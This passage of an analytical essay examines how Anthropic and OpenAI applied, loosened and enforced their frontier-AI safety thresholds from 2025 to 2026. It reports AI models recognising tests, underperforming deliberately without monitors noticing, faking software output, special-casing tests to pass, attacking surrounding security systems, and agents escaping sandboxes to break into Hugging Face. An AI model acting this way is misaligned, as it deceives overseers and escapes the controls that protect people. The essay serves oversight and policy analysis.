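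The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial supports a modest effect but does not settle whether models like these cross a threshold. Its upper limit of 2.62 is just below Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8x, but Anthropic set that figure for written plans, and nobody has shown that it means the same thing for laboratory work. The trial may also understate the danger. Participants had four hours' training in using AI and could not study between sessions, whereas the attacker in Karnofsky's example has six months. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of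 the worst case.

The models were also out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, because participants had used those available in mid-2025. Almost eight months had passed since the trial began, which is about as long as a sixfold safety buffer lasts if effective compute grows 15x a year. A developer that waited for the best available evidence would therefore receive it at about the time its next models reached the dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI developers, helped fund the trial, so the companies evidently saw the need for such evidence, but they had to decide about their own models before it arrived.

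### Tests that models outgrow

In the meantime, developers rely on quicker tests, which no longer provide reassurance once models pass them. On the virology questions with images, Anthropic used the average expert score as its cutoff. By May 2025, all three Claude models it compared had passed that cutoff, and Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning it no longer provided useful information. OpenAI used 18 programming questions from its job interviews to help measure whether models could do its engineers' work, and models had saturated that test too by July 2025.

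Some tests never had a clear threshold. Anthropic used a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, whose writers expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 scored 45%, but nobody had yet measured how experts actually scored or knew what score would indicate danger. Anthropic used the test only to check whether each model did much better than the last, and acknowledged that a series of small improvements could pass an important threshold without any one of them attracting attention.

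Models that search the internet can also find the answers to test questions. OpenAI lowered a published score for its earlier model o3 after it removed questions whose answers were online, and Anthropic found that some of its computational biology tasks rewarded looking up the literature over doing the analysis. These errors make a model look more capable than it is, but other problems can make it look less capable. When the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds' thought instead of working through a long series of steps, and its scores on two tests fell below those of o3. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do.

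Capabilities outside biology are also hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take humans. In June 2026 it published three different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

Developers respond by writing harder tests, but these take longer to write, run and compare with human performance. Determining a model's status also takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, as Anthropic observed, so measurement is slowest when the developer has the least time.

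### Tests that models recognise

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that this can change how they behave.

Models' ability to recognise tests most undermines tests of whether a model would harm people of its own accord, because good behaviour proves little if the model may have known it was being tested. Tests of ability, such as whether a model could help a novice with biology, are less affected if testers fine-tune the model carefully, as Hubinger argued in 2023. Even then, a model that recognised such a test could deliberately underperform.

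Cruder failures have already occurred. On one SecureBio task, ChatGPT agent could not install a piece of biological design software, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real program. In a programming exercise, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that checked which test was running and returned the error message that test expected. Neither failure required a plan to deceive the model's makers, but testers who trusted the output would have overrated both models.

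### The developer as judge

When test results have been inconclusive, people at the developer have so far decided whether a model has reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Outside firms such as Deloitte ran or graded several tests but had no vote in that decision.

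Anthropic's thresholds for AI research depend even more on inside knowledge. A model reaches one of them when it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Anthropic's tests for this threshold included a survey of its own researchers and engineers about their experience working with the model. They know the work better than anyone else could, but their employer would face heavy new obligations if they concluded that the model could do the job.

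A higher threshold concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean roughly a doubling of the pace. Applying this criterion requires knowing how fast progress would have been without the AI. Even the past pace is uncertain, since the fastest rate consistent with the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress is nearly three times the slowest. A company that measures its own work consistently can probably detect a change more precisely than that range suggests, but outsiders would struggle to tell a doubled pace from an ordinary good year.

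Anthropic's more recent judgements on weapons also rely heavily on discretion. Under its 2026 policy, the CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. It also reports that Anthropic made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risk remained low, because the model had saturated many of the tests. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, yet judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements can both be true, but no published test distinguishes helping skilled people substantially from helping them make something new.

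Karnofsky has said that he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the next level of capabilities, because finding otherwise would have obliged the company to stop or slow down alone. He doesn't think that the company made any unreasonable calls. That opinion doesn't have the weight of an independent review, since he helped to run the process, but his account of the pressure is more persuasive because it runs against his employer's interest.

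Publishing test results helps only partly. Anthropic (2026) summarises each model's safety tests on its website, and OpenAI's system cards are long and detailed. Both companies withhold some results that might help an attacker, which is sensible but leaves readers to trust them on the points that matter most. Safeguards are also hard for outsiders to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's system card, criticises OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have met its own security standard for High models. It adds that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove such a claim.

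### Was the rule working?

No company could say whether its model had reached a threshold, which may suggest that the thresholds failed. Defenders can reply that the rule worked as intended, because a commitment to apply safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out was designed for cases where nobody can tell. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted some inconvenience, used some computing power and blocked some harmless requests to guard against a danger they had not shown to exist. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something like its policy.

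This defence is strong for the cases of 2025. If Claude Opus 4 had not needed the safeguards, Anthropic would have done some unnecessary security work and frustrated a few biologists, and it could still have removed the safeguards later. If the model had needed them and Anthropic had released it without them, the company might have helped someone start an epidemic.

The defence is harder to apply at the next level, where the safeguards do not exist. Anthropic expected that a model able to help state weapons programmes would need protection against theft by states, which it had no quick way to build. If it could not rule out the danger, it would have to pause, perhaps for years, on evidence that would persuade few outsiders. Under ASL-3, the same kind of uncertainty led it to add a classifier, whereas a pause would put its place in the industry at risk. The rule's success with ASL-3 is therefore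 little evidence that a company would follow it if the only safeguard were to pause.

### Thresholds by an earlier standard

Another objection is that the companies keep moving the thresholds as they approach them. A contributor to LessWrong proposed "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as if they had written their commitments a few years ago and carry out whatever they would have promised then. A commitment from 2020, for example, might have required a pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done such things, and the contributor considers a debatable case only slightly less worrying than a clear one. Since nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, the contributor argues, development should stop at least until safety researchers agree on them and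 companies have put them in place.

Anthropic's virology test gives this argument some support. The company considered the threshold reached if a model matched the average expert. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher, but Anthropic decided that the test was no longer very informative and released the model under ASL-2. Someone told in 2020 that an AI could outscore expert virologists on questions about their own work might well have expected the strictest safeguards to begin at that point.

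But the observer might have been wrong about what the score implied. In the laboratory trial, novices mostly failed with or without help from models that had excellent scores on biology tests. People in 2020 had no experience of systems that score so well but help so little in the lab, and a commitment written then would probably have used exam results as the trigger. Holding companies to it would have preserved that error along with the safeguard. The proposal also lets its supporters choose, with hindsight, which promises people would have made, and there is no text to check those promises against.

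The objection about exam scores is a weaker answer to the example of deceptive behaviour. Researchers stopped worrying about deception because they became used to seeing it in models too weak to do much damage, not because they learned that it was harmless. The same behaviour in a stronger model could be as dangerous as people had feared. For thresholds of this kind, a company could meet part of the objection by writing down which results would make it stop before it tests a new model, and by publicly explaining any later decision that one of those results did not count.

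## April 2025 to February 2026: companies loosen their promises

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its trial framework with a revised Preparedness Framework. The new version allowed OpenAI to lower its required safeguards in an area if another company released a system with "high" or "critical" abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that the world would then already face the danger, and that its own safeguards could do less to prevent it.

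OpenAI attached four conditions. It would rigorously confirm that a rival had done this, determine that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The first condition is hard to meet. Three months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology without definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, even though its testers had full access to it. To use the clause, OpenAI would need firmer evidence about a rival's model, which it could examine only from outside. It will rarely be able to use the clause unless it relaxes the condition, in which case the clause will apply whenever a rival looks careless.

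Anthropic already had a similar clause. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

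### A footnote changed eight days before it mattered

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had existed for twenty months when the company first had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under that standard, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers it had to be able to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

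The change in wording mattered if an engineer with authorised access to the model's weights decided to copy them for money. Under the old wording, Anthropic arguably had to be able to stop that engineer before it released an ASL-3 model. Karnofsky has since said that people disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it covered even technically sophisticated employees with access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, where it had spent much of its effort.

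Anthropic decided that the standard did not require it to stop such an employee, rather than delaying the model until it could. Its rules allowed this because the board could amend the policy at any time. The decision may have been sensible, because someone who already has permission to handle the weights is among the hardest thieves to stop. But anyone who had read the policy two weeks before the release would have expected a stricter standard than the one Anthropic applied.

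### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Nine months later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund compare the two texts and find these main losses:

- Anthropic deleted the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level.
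- It stopped setting out rising safety levels in advance. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, and the new one does so only for the next.
- It no longer promises by itself to reach RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. That is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- It removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, along with the safeguards attached to it.
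- It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, without explaining why.

The research threshold that Anthropic removed was the one it was closest to reaching. It covered models that could do a junior researcher's whole job. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks of misalignment and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It removed the threshold on 24 February. The remaining research threshold covers AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

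Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety. The safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. On this point, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

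Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by Futurism.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. If its competitors adopt strong safeguards, it will match them. If neither condition holds, it is free to continue.

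A company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can delay. If it pauses while they continue at the same speed, it loses a month of lead each month. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the company has eight months' warning, it needs to pause for 28 months. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A three-month lead would cover about a tenth of the 28 months. Even a twelve-month lead, which Anthropic could claim only by ignoring its American rivals, would cover 43%.

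Anthropic would also have to know how it compares with its competitors, but Karnofsky points out that a developer can hardly know what safeguards its competitors use or how capable their unreleased models are. He thinks promising to pause whenever evidence about rivals is missing would be reckless, and he rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of the appendix as low.

The exceptions in these texts have widened over time, as the table shows.

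| Text | When the company may apply weaker safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
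| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a "high" or "critical" system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The normal case, unless Anthropic has a significant lead or its rivals adopt strong safeguards | Explain the decision in a published report |

Anthropic has revised version 3 several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. The same update specified that the research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. At the start of July 2026 the newest version on Anthropic's list was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

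### What replaced the old promises

Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will apply whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The first group is fairly modest. It includes keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also covers a new danger, "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how people train or use its successors. Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities in this area and how it monitors them. At the research threshold, it promises to pursue its own goals, set out in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.

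The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but states that they are not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than they do. If the company decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

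These reports go further than the scores in a system card because Anthropic has to explain how its evidence supports an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the company's argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment the company does not know about is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Critics can dispute each claim separately, which they could not do if the company said only that a model was below a threshold. But Campos's 2023 complaint still applies to the wording, since readers may disagree about what probability "very unlikely" means.

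Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model is "highly capable", a very demanding standard, and if the company has heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky would ideally have set the requirement earlier, but he defends the late start because the practice is untried and reviewers must be free of conflicts of interest. That is difficult when so many people in AI safety know Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

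Outsiders have still begun to examine the companies' work. METR questioned the methods of one Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report. He argued that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The public can therefore learn from an outside review that the danger is growing more quickly, while no one else can check the reasons.

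### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite, which he began pushing for in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic. He is married to the company's president, so his household benefits if Anthropic does well. He wrote that his views were his own and accepted significant responsibility for the new policy.

Karnofsky says that in 2023 he and METR wanted to make companies build safeguards urgently, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim, and that none of these three aims depended on ironclad promises. Documents from the time partly support this account. METR's outline contained an escape clause, and Karnofsky suggested one in his 2024 paper on if-then commitments. But METR also listed readiness to pause among the five parts of a good policy, and Karnofsky's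 paper included a delay "if needed" in its definition of these commitments and mentioned an exception for rivals only later.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best against jailbreaks. To block them, engineers had to build good classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partner companies that sell access to Claude had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and they disagreed about which requests were dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support made it harder for any of them to neglect the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work deserved so much of the company's energy, but he takes it as proof that a policy can make a company do something it would otherwise do badly.

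He thinks the effect on security was mixed. Anthropic built up its security team faster, but it concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights. He worries that it neglected many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky argues that the higher levels did harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to withstand state attackers by then without a pause, possibly of years, or restrictions on the models that would have much the same effect. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security step by step and hope that the models reached the thresholds later. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. He has also said that the threat of a forced stop put great pressure on the company to find that its models had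 not reached the thresholds. He expects Anthropic to be more candid about risk now that a frank answer has milder consequences.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would help. He fears that people would treat it as a false alarm, and he rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by holding back if each could trust the other. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity to overtake. He adds that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes a truce than one that has dropped back. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, which he has written down in a private document, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them precisely enough to base a promise on them.

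In this part of his argument, he treats the political climate mostly as a fact to which Anthropic must adapt. One reader replied that the people who run the leading companies help create that climate, and that Dario Amodei had opened many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund make a similar point more gently, arguing that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must campaign harder for regulation than it has.

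### Goals that a company can reach

The old policy described the safeguards that would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone could build them. The Roadmap is instead based on what Anthropic's staff believe they can achieve. The change reflects a general view that people do more when their goals are within reach. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

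The early results support him on speed. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised and finished an internal report on its data-retention rules. A harder goal was an internal system that could find as much as all the jailbreak hunters in its bug bounty combined, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. It reported success in October 2026, by its own assessment.

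An outsider can learn little about the remaining danger from whether a company meets such goals. Launching research into extreme security is a much smaller step than achieving it, and a company can meet all its goals while its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. A goal based on the risk shows how far the company still has to go, even if the goal is out of reach. Anthropic has kept goals of this kind in its recommendations to the industry, and it promises to discuss the gap between those recommendations and its own practice in its Risk Reports. However, it no longer has to close that gap before it continues development.

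The new policy answers the planning critique better than the old one in one respect, because the Roadmap contains concrete steps with dates. The old policy named ASL-4 without defining it or explaining how anyone would get there. In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also pointed out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, so a company that does less is not doing enough by Anthropic's own analysis.

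### The people who had relied on the promise

Much of the anger in February 2026 was about what people had believed since 2023. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast, unable to steer towards the Sirens. He said they had also told him, at various events, that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not.

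*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Mowshowitz collected many of these reactions, also includes an older exchange. Someone had complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions, not claiming that the company would never change them. He accepts that people should expect less from such policies, because he had always thought their value depended on governments turning them into law. The online market on whether Anthropic would pause for a month had once stood at 35% but was now close to zero.

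Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also revealed that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, so for more than a year outsiders were judging the company by a promise that some of its staff were already working to replace.

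Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked when the company stopped regarding the commitments as firm, believed it had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to binding rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed that it had made regulation less likely.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises. He noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and said he wanted people to judge each revision on its merits. Habryka answered that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can remove the condition whenever they like. He added that if Anthropic had meant to follow the policy only while its rivals did something similar, it could have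 written that at the start.

Anthropic could also have used the exit clause it wrote in 2024, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger and lobby the US government. Karnofsky considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until the company had to invoke the clause. He decided against this because staff would have had two incompatible sets of goals, and because he expected that nobody would be alarmed or do anything if Anthropic invoked it. The clause was meant to produce a public admission that a rival's recklessness had forced Anthropic to act, but Anthropic instead published a new policy and explained why the old one had been badly designed.

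Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The loss also seemed smaller to them because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worried, however, that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adopting anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

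### Bad design or competition?

Karnofsky says that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that his view of the political climate was not new. The company's other statements put more emphasis on competition. Two of the three reasons in its announcement concern what governments and other developers will do, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two explanations overlap, because a promise that is workable only without competitors is badly designed for a company that has them.

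The timing of the changes looks suspicious.

| Change | How close the old rule was to applying |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: Anthropic drops its duty to define the next safety level in advance | 52 days before it released its first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025: it narrows the ASL-3 security standard | 8 days before the same release |
| 24 February 2026: it removes the entry-level research threshold | 14 days after it wrote that ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult |

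This pattern is not conclusive, since people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. The direction of the changes is more informative, because each of the three spared Anthropic something it would soon have had to do. Some other revisions added requirements. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and version 3.0 requires it to report on risky internal models. Mowshowitz reads the new text as also requiring security measures to cover insider threats again.

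Anthropic does not always give way under pressure, either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day the new policy appeared, the US Defense Secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the broken promise, credited Anthropic for standing up to the government. He concluded that people should put more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

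Better evidence would come from commitments that involve no ambiguous threshold. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Checking whether a company has done these things requires no biology test. If ambiguous thresholds were the main problem, Anthropic should be willing to bind itself firmly on such matters, even when doing so is expensive. If cost was the main problem, it should prefer duties that are clear and cheap. The Trust's new powers over outside reviews and the duty to publish reports are both cheap.

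A second test concerns Karnofsky's claim that the penalty was distorting the company's judgement. In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed its finding that it met the remaining research threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Karnofsky's theory predicts that a company that no longer fears the consequences will make such a finding early, on a forecast. The finding also illustrates the critics' complaint. The old policy had a threshold for dramatic acceleration that Anthropic measured in nearly the same way, and people generally understood that meeting it required protection against state attackers. Under the new policy, the main consequence of meeting the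 threshold is that Anthropic pursues its Roadmap.

The most direct test is whether Anthropic will give up a lead when it cannot show that its models are safe. In autumn 2026 it disclosed that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check when the work was good enough for training to go ahead. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly set it back. A six-week delay would use up part of a lead of a few months, but it is much shorter than the pause the old policy might have required.

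## July to October 2026: companies pause after thresholds and incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI still had a written duty to pause, though Anthropic had removed most of its own. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The version in force dated from April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. It also reaches that threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

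OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Before release, the safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI already applied that condition to the release of High models, but for Critical models it also applied during development, whether or not OpenAI meant to release them.

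As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written the Critical standard, and said it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level. On a literal reading, the halt would end once the company had specified its safeguards, which takes less time than building them. The duty to minimise risk during development makes this difference matter much less. OpenAI's leadership still made the final decision, and the company told its Safety Advisory Group to keep recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

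### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

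OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its leading training runs. Its monitors did not cover every case in which a model could use tools.

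OpenAI first stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

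### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August, while OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Framework. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that it might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

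This was less than the halt described in the Framework. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that it specified the controls on the day it raised the alarm. However, it described them in blog posts, and the published Framework had no standard for Critical models to compare them with. An outsider who knew the test results would have known that OpenAI had to act on Astra during development, but not how much work had to stop.

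On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical. The uncertainty had lasted 25 days, whereas Anthropic still had no compelling evidence about Claude Opus 4's biological risk after nine months. The cyber question was settled sooner mostly because testers can safely have a model attack real software on their own machines and see whether it breaks in. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

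Astra scored 100% on a quick benchmark of known flaws, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. The rating also required judgement, because the Framework refers to "many" well-protected systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter rating.

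The rating did not lead to another pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, though it kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the announcement, because it had decided that its safeguards met the Framework's condition for release. Only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

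OpenAI published some of its evidence for that decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitors were left to catch the rest. OpenAI also ran tests that gave a model a very hard task and deliberately left it a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

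Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason for caution is that models may recognise a test. Another is that OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

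### A second escape, and a model held back

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past its network isolation and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Russian news outlet The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

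Thirty-three days earlier, OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation as one of the improvements it would make before resuming work. It had restarted its largest run because it judged that the new requirements were in place. The September escape did far less damage than the July attack, but it showed that the company had ended its summer pause with a gap in one of the safeguards it had paused to build.

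OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just released. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives a more general reason, naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

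### What caused each pause

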